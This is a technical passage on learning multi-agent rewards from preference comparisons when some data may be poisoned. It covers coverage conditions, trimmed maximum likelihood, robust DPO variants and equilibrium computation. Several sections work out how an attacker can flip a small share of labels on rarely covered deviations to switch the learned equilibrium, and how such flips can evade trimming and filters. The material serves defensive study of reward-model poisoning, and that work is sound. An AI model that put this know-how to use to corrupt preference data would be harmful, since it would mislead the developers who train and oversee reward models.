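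Preference data needs a second matrix, Σ⁻, which is the average of the same product for the difference in features between the two trajectories of a pair. Nika and colleagues define uniform coverage by the conditions

Σ ⪰ ξ_P × I and Σ⁻ ⪰ ξ_R × H × I

where I is the identity matrix, H is the number of steps, and ⪰ means that the left side is at least as large as the right in every direction. The constants ξ_P and ξ_R must be positive. For unilateral coverage, the comparison is with the matrices that would result if agent i followed some policy πᵢ while the others kept to the equilibrium π*:

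Σ ⪰ C_P × Σ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) and Σ⁻ ⪰ C_R × Σ⁻(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ)

These conditions must hold for every agent and every policy πᵢ. The data then provides, in each direction, at least a fixed fraction of the information that watching the deviation itself would provide.

The condition on Σ ensures that the learner can predict which states follow from which actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it also ensures that the learner can estimate the rewards, because the data contains a reward for every step. But comparisons contain only reward differences, and a dataset can include every outcome many times and still lack the comparisons the learner needs.

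Suppose people compare Stag/Stag only with Hare/Hare, and the two mismatched outcomes only with each other. All four outcomes may appear equally often, so Σ looks ideal. But adding 3 to agent 1's reward for both mismatched outcomes doesn't change the probability of any label. Agent 1's reward for hunting hare alone could therefore be 1.9 or 4.9, and Stag/Stag is an equilibrium only if it is 1.9. The condition on Σ⁻ detects the missing comparisons.

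Uniform coverage also needs a small correction when every joint action has its own feature. Raising all rewards equally never changes a label, so Σ⁻ is always zero in that direction and ξ_R can't be positive. Fixing one joint action's reward at zero and dropping its feature solves the problem.

### Training with and without deviations

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in four simulated tasks. In Spread, agents have to occupy separate landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three predators chase a prey whose policy is fixed. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a landmark that only the other one knows. The fourth task is the Overcooked kitchen. They collected 38,400 trajectories for each of the first three tasks and 960 for Overcooked, and used a simulated Bradley-Terry labeller to compare pairs of trajectories.

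They mixed play from four kinds of groups: all experts, experts with one weaker agent, all weaker agents, and agents acting at random. The table lists the proportions in that order, along with the average return after training in three of the tasks. Higher returns are better.

| Dataset | Proportions | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
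| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

The most direct test of unilateral data compares Mix-Unilateral with Mix-Expert, which replaces the groups containing one weaker agent with more expert play. The difference was large in Overcooked, although results varied a lot between runs (±27 and ±55). There was almost no difference in Spread and Reference. In Tag, which requires precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

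The researchers go too far in saying these results confirm that unilateral coverage is necessary, because the algorithm trained the agents to maximise their combined reward and the tests measured the group's return, not the Nash gap. The results are better evidence that a reward model learns little from comparisons between trajectories that all look alike. In Reference, adding random play to the expert data was enough to fix the problem.

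Because each label judges a whole trajectory, a reward model can assign all the reward to the last step and still predict the labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a penalty to training for large changes in reward between neighbouring steps. The penalty raised the return in the Reference environment from −21.86 to −18.89, but made little difference in Overcooked and slightly lowered the return in Tag.

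The other addition is a form of pessimism. A separate model learns to imitate the behaviour in the dataset, and agents lose reward for actions to which this model assigns a low probability. Without this penalty, the agents in Overcooked scored 0 even with the Diversified data, compared with 238.89 when the penalty was applied.

Neither addition solved the problems with larger groups. With seven agents in Spread, training on Mix-Unilateral data gave a return of −25.48 per agent, which was worse than the −23.62 from acting at random. The researchers didn't poison any of the data, so the experiments don't show whether varied data protects against an attack.

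### How poison exploits thin coverage

An attacker can poison preference labels, like numerical rewards, with few changes when deviations are rare in the data. Suppose a dataset for Stag and Hare has 10,000 comparisons, each between Stag/Stag and another outcome. The other outcome is Hare/Hare in 9,840 of them, and each of the two mismatched outcomes appears in only 80. An attacker who can rewrite 1 percent of the dataset, or 100 comparisons, can replace all the data on one agent's deviation from Stag/Stag.

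Stag/Stag gives an agent 2.1 more than hunting hare alone, so honest labels favour it in about 71 of the 80 comparisons. The attacker can make the deviation look profitable by flipping only 32 of those 71 labels, and needs another 32 flips to do the same for the other agent. Hare is then dominant for both agents, and the attack has changed only 0.64 percent of the data. The same result required 14.3 percent in the earlier calculation, where all pairs of outcomes appeared equally often.

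In general, if honest labels favour staying over a deviation with probability P, and the learner estimates this difference only from direct comparisons, the deviation must appear in more than a share

ε / (P − 0.5)

of all comparisons to prevent such a reversal. With ε at 1 percent, that is about 256 of the 10,000 comparisons when the reward difference is 2.1, and about 2,000 when it is 0.2.

The difference between covering 16 joint actions and covering 1,024 therefore matters more with poisoned data than with clean data. For five agents with four actions each, protecting each of the 15 deviations with 2.56 percent of the comparisons takes 38 percent of the dataset. No dataset, however large, could protect all 1,023 alternatives to the equilibrium this way, because each comparison contains only two outcomes. Features that several joint actions share can reduce the requirement, because comparing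 one joint action then also provides information about others.

Nika and colleagues' guarantee under uniform coverage has a similar limit, because it requires ξ_R to be at least 5ε. In the dataset above, with the reward of Stag/Stag fixed at zero, ξ_R is 0.008. At 1 percent corruption it would have to be at least 0.05, so each mismatched outcome would have to appear in at least 500 comparisons. The coverage constants also appear in the denominators of the robust bounds, so thinner coverage weakens every guarantee.

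An attacker can also interfere with the coverage check. Epsilon-corruption allows new trajectories, so the attacker could delete all 80 records of a deviation, or invent 80 records of one that never happened. The defender can allow for invented records. In a one-step game with feature lists of norm at most 1, each sample adds at most 4 to the squared difference along any direction, so rewriting a share ε of the data raises Σ⁻ by at most 4ε in any direction. If the smallest value of Σ⁻ in any direction is 0.09 in the received data and ε is 1 percent, it was at least 0.05 in the clean data.

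### Checks that don't require knowing the equilibrium

Unilateral coverage is defined relative to an equilibrium, which is what training is meant to find. Chen and Zhang (2026) therefore call the condition circular in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*.

A practitioner can get around this by checking the joint policy that the learner proposes. If the data covers that policy and every unilateral deviation from it, and no agent could plausibly gain much by deviating, then the policy is close to an equilibrium, even if the data doesn't cover any other equilibrium.

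Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, turn this idea into a procedure for small one-step games with numerical payoffs:

1. Use half of the log to fit several payoff models, from a simple one without interactions between agents to more complex ones.
2. Compute a CCE for each model and mix it with the logged behaviour, which gives one candidate joint policy per model.
3. List every candidate together with every way of replacing one agent's action in it.
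4. Use the other half of the log to bound the error of each model on everything in the list.
5. Decline to answer if the log can't contain some of the required joint actions, or if a bound is too loose. Otherwise return the simplest model whose worst error bound is close to the best available, with an upper limit on the CCE gap of its candidate.

An ordinary test on held-out data can miss errors that matter when an agent deviates. Suppose a model mispredicts the outcome of one pair of actions by agents 1 and 2, and agent 1 took its action in only 1 percent of the log. If agent 1 switches to that action permanently, the squared error on that pair counts 100 times as much as it did in the test.

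In simulated games with three agents, the procedure gave a limit in 91.7 percent of the cases where the log could contain all the necessary joint actions, and gave none in all the others. Every limit was correct but loose. The median limit was 0.27 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, none was 0.05 or lower, and the true gap was typically about 28 percent of the limit. The task was harder with larger groups. For three of nine combinations of group size and coverage, even 1.28 million samples were too few to meet the researchers' target.

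Wang and colleagues assume clean data and known probabilities for the logged actions. Poisoned data could make their limits wrong without making them any looser. One remedy would be to widen the error bound for each joint action by the largest share of its records that the attacker could have changed. If the attacker can change 100 records, the bound widens by about 0.1 for a joint action with 1,000 records. For a joint action with only 80, the bound would cover the whole scale, so the procedure would give no answer.

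In larger games, a dataset can rarely cover every deviation from even one policy. Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for the candidate most likely to be close to an equilibrium, without trying to verify that it is close. They train several models of the game on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing information. Their method penalises policies for which the models disagree, including about what happens when the other player deviates.

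They tested it on a bargaining game, measuring how much a player could gain by deviating in the true game. With 2,000 recorded games of random play, the average gain was 1.40, against 2.79 for an existing method that ignores the disagreement. With only 500 games, the figures were 3.98 and 4.88, and mixing the existing method's solution with imitation of the data did slightly better, at 3.79.

Imitation did badly when the data came from a mixture of five equilibria. This can happen because agents copy the frequencies in the data independently. In Stag and Hare, for example, if half the records show Stag/Stag and half show Hare/Hare, the agents will mismatch half the time. Deviations therefore still need to be checked even when the data shows good behaviour.

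Disagreement between models is also a poor test for poisoned data. If an attacker rewrites all 80 records of a deviation in the same way, models trained on them will probably agree on the wrong answer.

Chen and Zhang solve this by choosing a known reference policy and requiring the data to cover deviations from it instead of from the unknown equilibrium. A practitioner can check this coverage directly. For example, suppose the reference agents choose independently among four actions with equal probability, and the data comes from them. Then no unilateral deviation makes any joint action more than four times as likely as it is in the data.

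In return, the method penalises agents for moving away from the reference, and its guarantee applies to the game with this penalty included. The bound contains the factor exp(ηm), where m is the number of agents and a larger η means a weaker penalty. At η = 1, this factor is about 148 for five agents and 22,000 for ten. The analysis also assumes one-step games with numerical rewards and no poisoning.

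A check on the log cannot establish the payoff of a deviation missing from the log unless the payoffs have some known structure. Wang and colleagues prove this with two games that differ only in what happens when agent 1 takes an unlogged action. In the worst case, no test can tell the games apart better than random guessing. A check also cannot show whether an unrecorded equilibrium would have a higher payoff, or whether the assumed value of ε is high enough.

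New data can settle some of these questions. A practitioner could have four agents follow the proposed policy while the fifth deviates, and ask trusted people to compare the results with normal play. In a one-step game, 300 honest comparisons for each of the 15 deviations (4,500 in total) would measure small reward differences to within about 0.12. But this requires running the agents, which offline training is meant to avoid, and some deviations may be too dangerous to try outside a simulator.

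## Estimating each agent's rewards from corrupted comparisons

Even when the data covers every deviation that matters, the learner has to fit each agent's rewards without knowing which samples are corrupt. The single-agent method of Mandal and colleagues discards the samples that fit worst, and Nika and colleagues run it once per agent. The proof carries over almost unchanged, but a reward estimate whose error is within the proven limit can still lead the agents to the wrong equilibrium.

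### Trimmed maximum likelihood

An ordinary fit uses every label, whereas trimmed maximum likelihood may leave some out. It chooses the reward weights θ together with a set S containing a share 1 − ε of the samples, so as to maximise

sum over samples n in S of log P_θ(oₙ | xₙ)

where oₙ is the label and xₙ is the difference in features between the two trajectories. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so Mandal and colleagues start with all weights at zero and alternate between two easier steps:

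1. Compute how probable each label is under the current weights, and set aside the fraction ε with the lowest probabilities.
2. Refit the weights to the samples that remain.

The procedure stops when a refit improves the average log-likelihood by less than about ε². It may stop at a suboptimal solution, but the proof allows for this when only the labels are corrupted.

Suppose people compare two outcomes 1,000 times and the true reward difference is 1, so that 731 labels favour the better outcome. An attacker flips 50 of these, leaving 681 labels for the better outcome and 319 for the worse, and the ordinary estimate falls to ln(681/319) = 0.76. A learner that assumes 5 percent corruption discards 50 of the 319 because they fit worst, which raises the estimate to ln(681/269) = 0.93.

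The learner can't distinguish the fake labels from the real ones among the 319, and on average only 8 of the 50 it drops are fake. Trimming still helps here because it removes the right number of labels from the right side. The table shows what happens when the assumed corruption is wrong, or when the attacker pushes the other way.

| Labels | No trimming | Trim 5% | Trim 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
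| 50 flipped against the better outcome | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 50 flipped in its favour | 1.27 | 1.53 | 1.88 |

Trimming clean data raises the estimate to 1.21, and collecting more data doesn't remove this error. If the attacker exaggerates the difference instead of hiding it, trimming exaggerates it further. Across the three rows, the largest error is 0.27 without trimming and 0.53 with the correct 5 percent trimmed. These results are consistent with the theorem, which limits the error to roughly a multiple of ε but doesn't guarantee that trimming beats an ordinary fit on any particular dataset.

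For a single pair of outcomes, trimming always shifts the estimate toward the majority label. If the true difference is 0.2, honest labels split 550 to 450. If an attacker flips 60 of the 550, the split becomes 490 to 510 and the ordinary estimate is −0.04, close to a tie. Trimming 6 percent of the labels then removes 60 honest ones from the smaller side, which moves the estimate further from the true value, to −0.17.

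### Why rewritten trajectories need a separate step

Trimming is more useful against samples that have an unusually large influence on the fit, which an attacker can create by rewriting trajectories. But the alternating procedure can fail when such samples are present.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, each between two trajectories that differ by 1 in a single feature whose true weight is 1. The attacker replaces 50 randomly chosen comparisons with fakes that differ by 10, each labelled as if the feature were bad. Samples with larger feature differences have more influence on the estimate, so these 50 move the ordinary estimate from 1 to about −0.02. Under this slightly negative weight, the fake labels are the most probable in the dataset, so the trimming step keeps them all and discards 50 genuine ones. The procedure settles at about −0.04. Discarding the 50 fakes would give a much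 better fit, but the procedure never reaches that fit from its starting point.

Mandal and colleagues therefore clean the features first. They use one part of the data to robustly estimate how much the feature differences vary in each direction. They then whiten the samples they will use for the fit, rescaling them so that clean data would have a variance of about 1 in every direction. A filter removes the samples that cause too much variance in any direction. In the example, the average squared difference should be 1 but is 5.95, almost entirely because of the 50 fakes. Without them, the estimate returns to 1.

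An attacker can avoid the filter by inventing trajectories with ordinary features, but each of these then shifts the estimate no more than an honest sample would. The filter's other weakness matters more for groups of agents. The theory behind it assumes that honest feature differences are rarely extreme, but when agents are well coordinated, deviations by one agent are both rare and unlike the rest of the log. In the earlier dataset, where only 80 of 10,000 comparisons showed a particular deviation, whitening would make those 80 stand out by about 11 standard deviations. A filter configured to expect 100 fake samples can't distinguish these 80 real ones from fakes, and may delete the only evidence about whether the deviation benefits the agent.

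### One fit per agent

Nika and colleagues extend the method to several agents by running trimmed maximum likelihood separately on each agent's labels. They then combine the guarantees with a union bound. If each of n estimates fails with probability at most δ/n, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ. This holds even if the failures are dependent, which they may be because all the estimates use the same trajectories.

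More agents cost little in this step. The theorem requires a number of comparisons on the order of

(H^1.5 / ε²) × (d + log(n/δ))

With ten time steps, ten features, ε at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, this comes to 4.1 million for one agent and 4.6 million for five, leaving out constants. The number grows as ε shrinks because the theorem requires random error to be smaller than the effect of the corruption. The error bound also depends on the number of agents through the factor exp(√log(n/(2δε))), which rises from 13.9 for one agent to 18.5 for five. Whitening and filtering use only the trajectories, so a practitioner could run them once for all the agents.

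So trimming protects each agent's rewards about as well as it would a single agent's, but it doesn't necessarily prevent a switch of equilibrium. In the Stag and Hare game, Stag has an advantage of 2.1 if the partner hunts stag, and Hare has an advantage of 1.9 if the partner hunts hare. Risk dominance picks the action with the larger advantage, here Stag.

Suppose agent 1's labels compare its two actions 5,000 times for each choice by its partner, and an attacker flips 60 labels in each case, or 1.2 percent of the total. The estimates become 1.98 for Stag and 2.01 for Hare, so the agent switches to Hare. Trimming the worst-fitting 1.2 percent of labels removes only labels that contradict the larger difference, and the estimates become 1.98 and 2.24. Trimming therefore doesn't change the number of flips the attacker needs, and it turns a near tie into a clear preference for the wrong action.

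Trimming doesn't protect rare deviations either. In the dataset with 80 comparisons per deviation, flipping 32 labels makes leaving Stag/Stag look profitable, with 39 labels for staying and 41 for deviating. Under the fitted rewards, each of these labels has a probability near one half, so none looks suspicious. By contrast, more than 1,000 honest labelling errors on the common comparison between Stag/Stag and Hare/Hare each have a probability of only 11 percent. A learner that trims 1 percent of the data removes about 100 of these errors and keeps the poisoned labels. The theorem doesn't cover this dataset because its coverage of deviations is too thin, but the algorithm still returns an answer.

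### Counting corruption across agents

Because ε counts samples, one flipped label counts as much towards ε as two rewritten trajectories. But a flipped label affects only one agent's fit, while a rewritten trajectory affects every agent's, and the attacker can choose the labels to push each agent's estimate up or down separately. The resulting errors are linked, so comparing the agents' reward models may not expose them.

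With five agents, an attacker who fully rewrites 2 percent of the samples corrupts 2 percent of each agent's data. Five separate attackers, say one dishonest contractor per agent, could also corrupt 2 percent of each agent's data by each flipping 2 percent of one agent's labels. But if no two attackers alter the same sample, 10 percent of the samples contain a flipped label, and the theorem requires ε to be 10 percent.

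Using the larger value hurts every agent. In the example with a true difference of 1, flipping 2 percent of the labels against the better outcome lowers the estimate to 0.90. Trimming 2 percent brings it to 0.97, while trimming 10 percent brings it to 1.32. The coverage condition ξ_R ≥ 5ε also becomes five times as strict. With 25 agents, the affected samples could reach 50 percent, where the theorem no longer applies, even though 98 percent of each agent's labels are uncorrupted.

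A practitioner can avoid most of this by separately tracking the share of samples with rewritten trajectories, which applies to all agents, and the share with flipped labels, which can differ between agents. The trimming routine takes ε as an input, and the union bound doesn't require the same value for each agent. Flipped labels also don't change the record of which states follow which actions, so the later steps that estimate the environment need only the share of rewritten trajectories. Tracking the two shares requires knowing how the data was collected, and it offers no advantage if one contractor supplies the labels for all five agents.

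### How far the true rewards could be from the estimate

The later steps require a confidence set for each agent rather than a single reward estimate. This set contains every reward function that is still plausible, so the learner can choose a joint policy that performs well whichever of them is correct. The shape of the set depends on the coverage of the comparison data.

Under uniform coverage, the data limits the error in every direction, so the confidence set is a ball around the estimated weights. The highest plausible reward of any joint action is its estimated reward plus the ball's radius times the length of its feature list, and the lowest is the same with a minus sign. For agent i, the radius is at most a constant times

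(ε / ξ_R) × exp(H + √log(n/(2δε)))

The radius grows almost in proportion to ε, which is the best possible rate, but exponentially with the number of steps H. The exponential growth comes from the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. When two trajectories differ a lot in total reward, almost all honest labels agree, so flipping a few of them changes the estimated difference a lot. Flipping 1 percent of the labels lowers a true difference of 1 only to 0.95, but it lowers a difference of 5 to 4.08 and a difference of 10 to 4.59.

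Rewards add up over the steps, so the total rewards of long trajectories can differ by large amounts. The factor exp(H) is 2.7 for one step, 148 for five and about 22,000 for ten. With ε at 1 percent, the bound is useless at ten steps and probably at five. The summary table in Nika and colleagues leaves this factor out, although their theorem includes it. The true exponent may be larger, because the argument depends on the largest possible difference in total reward, which under their assumptions can reach 2H√d rather than H. However, the factor stays small if total rewards stay within a small range regardless of trajectory length. Asking people to compare short stretches of behaviour would help for the same reason.

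Under unilateral coverage, some directions have little or no data, and no ball of useful size would contain the true weights. The confidence set instead includes every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the trimmed estimate does. The average log-likelihood may be lower by at most

κ = 6εH√d + (2d/m) × log(Hm/δ)

where m is the number of samples. The first term allows for corruption and the second for chance. If people compare Stag/Stag only with Hare/Hare, the reward for hunting hare alone has no effect on the likelihood, so the set contains every value the model permits. Mandal and colleagues use the same construction for one agent.

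This set can be very wide even with plenty of data. In a one-step game with four features, 10,000 comparisons and ε at 1 percent, κ is about 0.13. If all the comparisons are between the same two outcomes, whose true rewards differ by 1, the set includes every difference from about −0.1 to 2.3, although an attacker who flips 1 percent of the labels can move the ordinary estimate by only about 0.05. The likelihood is nearly flat around its peak, so moving the reward by Δ lowers it by only about Δ². Allowing a drop proportional to ε therefore permits a reward error proportional to √ε, and when corruption dominates, reducing ε by a factor of 100 narrows the set only about tenfold. This is why the guarantees under unilateral coverage contain √ε.

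The exponential factor remains here too. The proof converts a bound on label probabilities into a bound on rewards by multiplying by the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a label. That value is about 5 for a reward difference of 1 and 22,000 for a difference of 10. Mandal and colleagues show this factor in their bound, whereas Nika and colleagues treat it as a constant.

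### Robust losses in practice

People who train language models rarely use these algorithms. They more often change the loss function, usually that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward function. The modified losses differ mostly in their assumptions about how clever the source of the bad labels is.

The simplest assumption is that every label flips with the same known probability ε. Robust DPO, or rDPO, uses this to subtract the expected effect of the flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

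[(1 − ε) × L(reported winner, loser) − ε × L(loser, reported winner)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. As ε approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the labels carry no information. In the example with 1,000 labels, the same correction recovers the true difference of 1 when 5 percent of labels flip at random. If the attacker flips 50 labels against the better outcome, it gives 0.85, which is worse than trimming. On clean data it gives 1.13, so it also has a cost when ε is wrong, though a smaller one than trimming.

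Real errors are seldom uniform. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes FA-DPO, which lets the probability of a flip depend on the comparison. This is more realistic, but the correction is only as accurate as its model of who makes which errors. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that existing filters have much more trouble with errors that depend on the features of the behaviour than with uniform ones. GAPO, from *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome is fragile, without explicitly modelling the noise. It predicted preferences more accurately than dedicated robust methods, both when labels flipped at random and when the flips favoured shorter answers. However, a bias towards short answers is much easier to handle than an attacker who picks the most damaging comparisons.

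Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate a weight between 0 and 1 for each comparison. A weight of 1 keeps the label, one half ignores it, and 0 reverses it. In a language-model experiment, the model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 percent. Their theory covers a fixed share of flips, which may depend on the features. But it assumes that the first fit already points in the right direction and that whoever flips the labels does so without seeing them, and epsilon-corruption doesn't guarantee either condition.

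Luo and colleagues also prove how little a single label can reveal. Even someone who knew the true reward difference d, and considered a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether a label had been flipped with probability

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

That is 27 percent for a difference of 1 and 1.8 percent for a difference of 4. Methods that correct individual labels therefore work best where the right answer is obvious. The choice between Stag and Hare depends on whether one difference of about 2 is slightly larger than another, so an attacker can change it with labels that each look ordinary.

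Trim-K assumes an attacker closest to the one in the multi-agent theory. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that an attacker flips at most K labels of its choice. They remove the K comparisons with the largest feature differences, whatever their labels, because flipping those would do the most damage. The attacker can't influence which comparisons are removed unless it can also rewrite trajectories. The guarantee holds for every set of K flips and accounts separately for the harm from remaining flips and the harm from losing good data. The removed comparisons are also the most informative, so removing them reduces coverage. If all feature differences are equally large, as when each joint action has its own feature, the method has no basis for choosing which comparisons to remove. Yang and colleagues found that Trim-K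 helped most when the flips were concentrated on the high-impact comparisons.

All of these methods need the labels to be right more often than wrong, at least on the comparisons that matter. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) checked human labels for two simulated robotic-hand tasks and found that 60 and 55 percent contradicted the task's programmed reward. Random Bradley-Terry errors would average less than 50 percent, so either the errors were partly systematic or the people were judging something else. No ε below one half covers such data, or data from labellers who mostly misreport in the same direction. Evidence that doesn't come from labels can help. *TREND* (2025) trains three reward models that help filter one another's data, adds a few expert demonstrations, and copes with error rates of up to 40 percent. With several agents, however, demonstrations of good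 teamwork don't show the deviations whose rewards are uncertain.

Researchers developed all of these methods for a single model or agent, and no published work appears to test any of them on preference data for several agents. The corrections that work on a reward model would be easy to try because, like trimming, they can be run once per agent. The DPO versions are harder to transfer because DPO derives the reward from a single policy, and in a game an agent's best policy depends on what the other agents do.

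Running a correction separately for each agent also wastes information that only multi-agent data contains. Suppose an attacker either flips all five agents' labels on a comparison or leaves them all alone, and each agent's true reward difference is 1. A learner that uses one label misjudges whether the labels were flipped 27 percent of the time, while a learner that uses all five is wrong only 12 percent of the time if honest errors are independent across agents. An attacker could avoid this by flipping one agent's label per comparison, but it would then need to corrupt up to five times as many samples to do the same damage.

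## Computing a joint policy when the rewards are uncertain

Once the learner has a confidence set for each agent's rewards, it must choose one joint policy. A single agent can choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible rewards, and Mandal and colleagues show how to compute it. Their method doesn't carry over to several agents, where the learner instead needs a joint policy with a small Nash gap. Nika and colleagues (2026) give three algorithms for this, with error bounds that depend on ε in the same way as the best single-agent ones. But the proofs of two of the bounds are incomplete as printed, and the bounds are too loose to be informative beyond a few time steps.

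### One agent: searching for the worst plausible rewards

Let Θ be the confidence set, and let V(π, θ) be the expected total reward of policy π under reward weights θ. Mandal and colleagues aim for

max over π of min over θ in Θ of [ V(π, θ) − V(μ_ref, θ) ]

where μ_ref is one of the policies that generated the data. The subtraction is necessary because labels contain only reward differences.

The learner can solve this in reverse order. Let V*(θ) be the value of the best policy for θ. The learner first minimises V*(θ) − V(μ_ref, θ) over Θ, then trains a policy for the θ it finds. V(π, θ) is linear in θ, so V* is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex. Since Θ is also convex, the learner can start anywhere and move downhill without getting stuck in a local minimum.

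Under uniform coverage, the trimmed estimate is close to the true weights, so the learner can skip the search and run a robust reinforcement learning method once on that estimate. The resulting suboptimality gap is nearly proportional to ε.

With weaker coverage, the learner has to search over the weights, and its accuracy depends on how well it can find the downhill direction. Mandal and colleagues first assume a low relative condition number, meaning that the comparisons contain at least a fixed fraction of the information about how the target policy differs from μ_ref. The existing robust method returns a policy and an estimate of its value but not the gradient, so the learner estimates the gradient by shifting the weights slightly in random directions and checking how the estimated value changes.

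This loses accuracy. If each value may be off by f and the learner shifts the weights by s, the slope may be off by up to 2f/s. A larger s reduces this error but adds another, because the function curves over that distance. The total error is smallest when s is about √f, and is then also about √f. Since f is proportional to √ε under this coverage, the final error is proportional to ε^(1/4).

Mandal and colleagues then remove this loss by computing the slope directly. The slope of V* is the average amount of each feature that the best policy collects per episode. If it collects a feature twice per episode on average, raising that feature's weight by 0.1 raises the value by 0.2. To find these averages, they write the problem as a linear programme over how often a policy takes each action in each state. A primal-dual method solves this programme together with its companion problem, the dual,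 by taking small steps on both and using averages that resist corruption. The error is proportional to √ε, but the data must also have a bounded generalised coverage ratio, which limits how far the target policy's average features can lie in directions that the data covers thinly.

At ε = 1 percent, the three powers ε, √ε and ε^(1/4) equal 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32. If corruption falls a hundredfold, to ε = 0.01 percent, they equal 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1. The amount of computation differs even more. With five steps, ten features and ε at 1 percent, the random-shift method needs about 10¹² runs of the robust learner and the primal-dual method about 100, ignoring constants and coverage terms.

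### Why the search fails with several agents

For a group, the learner wants a joint policy whose Nash gap is small under every plausible reward function:

min over π of max over θ in Θ of Gap(π, θ)

Reversing the order no longer helps in choosing a policy, because the answer to the reversed problem is always zero. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so for any θ there is a joint policy with a gap of zero.

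Suppose that in Stag and Hare, the reward for Hare could be either −0.5 or 4.5. Stag/Stag has a gap of zero if it is −0.5, and Hare/Hare has a gap of zero if it is 4.5. But each has a gap of 1 in the other case, and no pair of independent policies can guarantee a gap below 1. (If the agents share a fair coin and both play Stag or both play Hare, the worst case is 0.5, so correlation can hedge against uncertain rewards.)

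The linear programme also fails. A single agent can carry out a mixture of two of its policies, but two independent agents cannot play a half-and-half mixture of Stag/Stag and Hare/Hare, because that requires them to coordinate. The set of independent joint policies is therefore not convex. Each agent's best deviation also changes with the other agents' policies. Nika and colleagues (2026) note that Markov games have no counterpart to the primal-dual theory behind the √ε result for a single agent.

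Unilateral coverage applies to an equilibrium of the true game, so the data may not cover the equilibria of another plausible reward function.

### Two agents with opposed interests

Zero-sum games are an intermediate case in which pessimism still works separately for each player. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied these games in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, using logged numerical rewards instead of preference labels. Player 1 wants the total payoff to be high and player 2 wants it to be low.

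Their algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. Estimate, by regression that resists corruption, the payoff of each joint action plus the value of what follows.
2. Subtract an allowance for uncertainty to get a low game, and add it to get a high game.
3. Solve both games. Keep player 1's policy from the low game and player 2's from the high game.
4. Pass the values of the two games back to the previous step and repeat.

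Player 1's policy earns at least the low value against any opponent, and player 2's policy concedes at most the high value. The difference between the two values therefore limits how much the players could gain by deviating. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 and an allowance of 0.1, the two values are −0.1 and 0.1, so the players could gain at most 0.2.

This works because players in a zero-sum game can combine policies from different equilibria without losing anything. In Stag and Hare, which is not zero-sum, combining agent 1's policy from Stag/Stag with agent 2's from Hare/Hare gives a Nash gap of 4.

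When the corrupted data has uniform coverage, the 2024 bound is H²dε, leaving out constants and random error. When only the clean data has coverage, and it covers only an equilibrium and its unilateral deviations, the bound is H²d^1.5√ε. An extra assumption about the features changes this to H²d³ε, which shrinks faster as ε falls, but with ten features it is smaller only when ε is below 0.1 percent.

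Nika and colleagues (2024) also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm, some game and attack will leave it with a gap on the order of Hdε, with probability at least 1/4. With five steps, ten features and 1 percent corruption, that is 0.5, while the upper bound under uniform coverage is 2.5. The largest possible gap is 5, so even the best guarantee allows a gap half that size. They also point out that without uniform coverage, a learner that doesn't know ε cannot be sure of approaching an equilibrium.

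### Minimising an estimated Nash gap

In general games, Nika and colleagues (2026) minimise an estimate of the gap directly. Under uniform coverage, each agent's confidence set is a ball, so the learner can compute the highest and lowest plausible reward of every joint action in every state. It uses half of the data to compute these bounds and the other half to learn which states follow which actions. The split has to be random because an attacker could otherwise put all its rewritten samples into the half for reward estimation and double the corruption there.

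The algorithm then works backwards from the last step to compute the cautious estimate, described earlier, of each joint policy's Nash gap. It uses optimistic values for deviating from the policy and pessimistic values for following it, and returns the joint policy with the smallest estimate.

In Stag and Hare, suppose each reward has a margin of error of 0.3. For Stag/Stag, the most an agent could plausibly get is 4.3 and the least it could get by staying is 3.7, so its estimated gap is 0.6. Staying counts as one of the possible deviations, so this estimate never falls to zero. For Hare/Hare, the figures are 2.2 and 1.6, which also give a gap of 0.6. Summed over the two agents, the estimated gap is 1.2 for both equilibria and 5.2 for the mismatched outcomes.

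The algorithm therefore does not favour Stag/Stag, although its reward is more than twice as large. A practitioner could break near-ties by total learned reward, as the tolerant rule described earlier does, without weakening the guarantee much.

Testing every joint policy is infeasible in all but tiny games. A game with three agents, two actions per agent, ten states and five steps has about 10⁴⁵ deterministic joint policies, and an equilibrium may require randomised ones.

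### The substitute gradient

With only unilateral coverage, the confidence set may be very wide in some directions, and the highest and lowest plausible rewards of each joint action are no longer useful. Nika and colleagues instead look for a single troublesome reward function in the set, then for a joint policy with a small gap under that function.

Ideally, they would find the rewards that make the gap of the output policy as large as possible. That policy depends on the rewards, so they use the gap of π*, the equilibrium that the data covers. For agent i, the slope of this gap is

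(average features when agent i makes its best deviation from π*) − (average features under π*)

The learner knows neither π* nor the best deviation, so it can't compute this. The algorithm substitutes

(average features of trajectories from μ) − (average features of trajectories from μ_ref)

where μ and μ_ref are the two policies that generated the data. It estimates both averages by a method that resists corruption, moves each agent's reward weights in this direction for T₁ steps, projects them back into the confidence set after each step, and averages the results.

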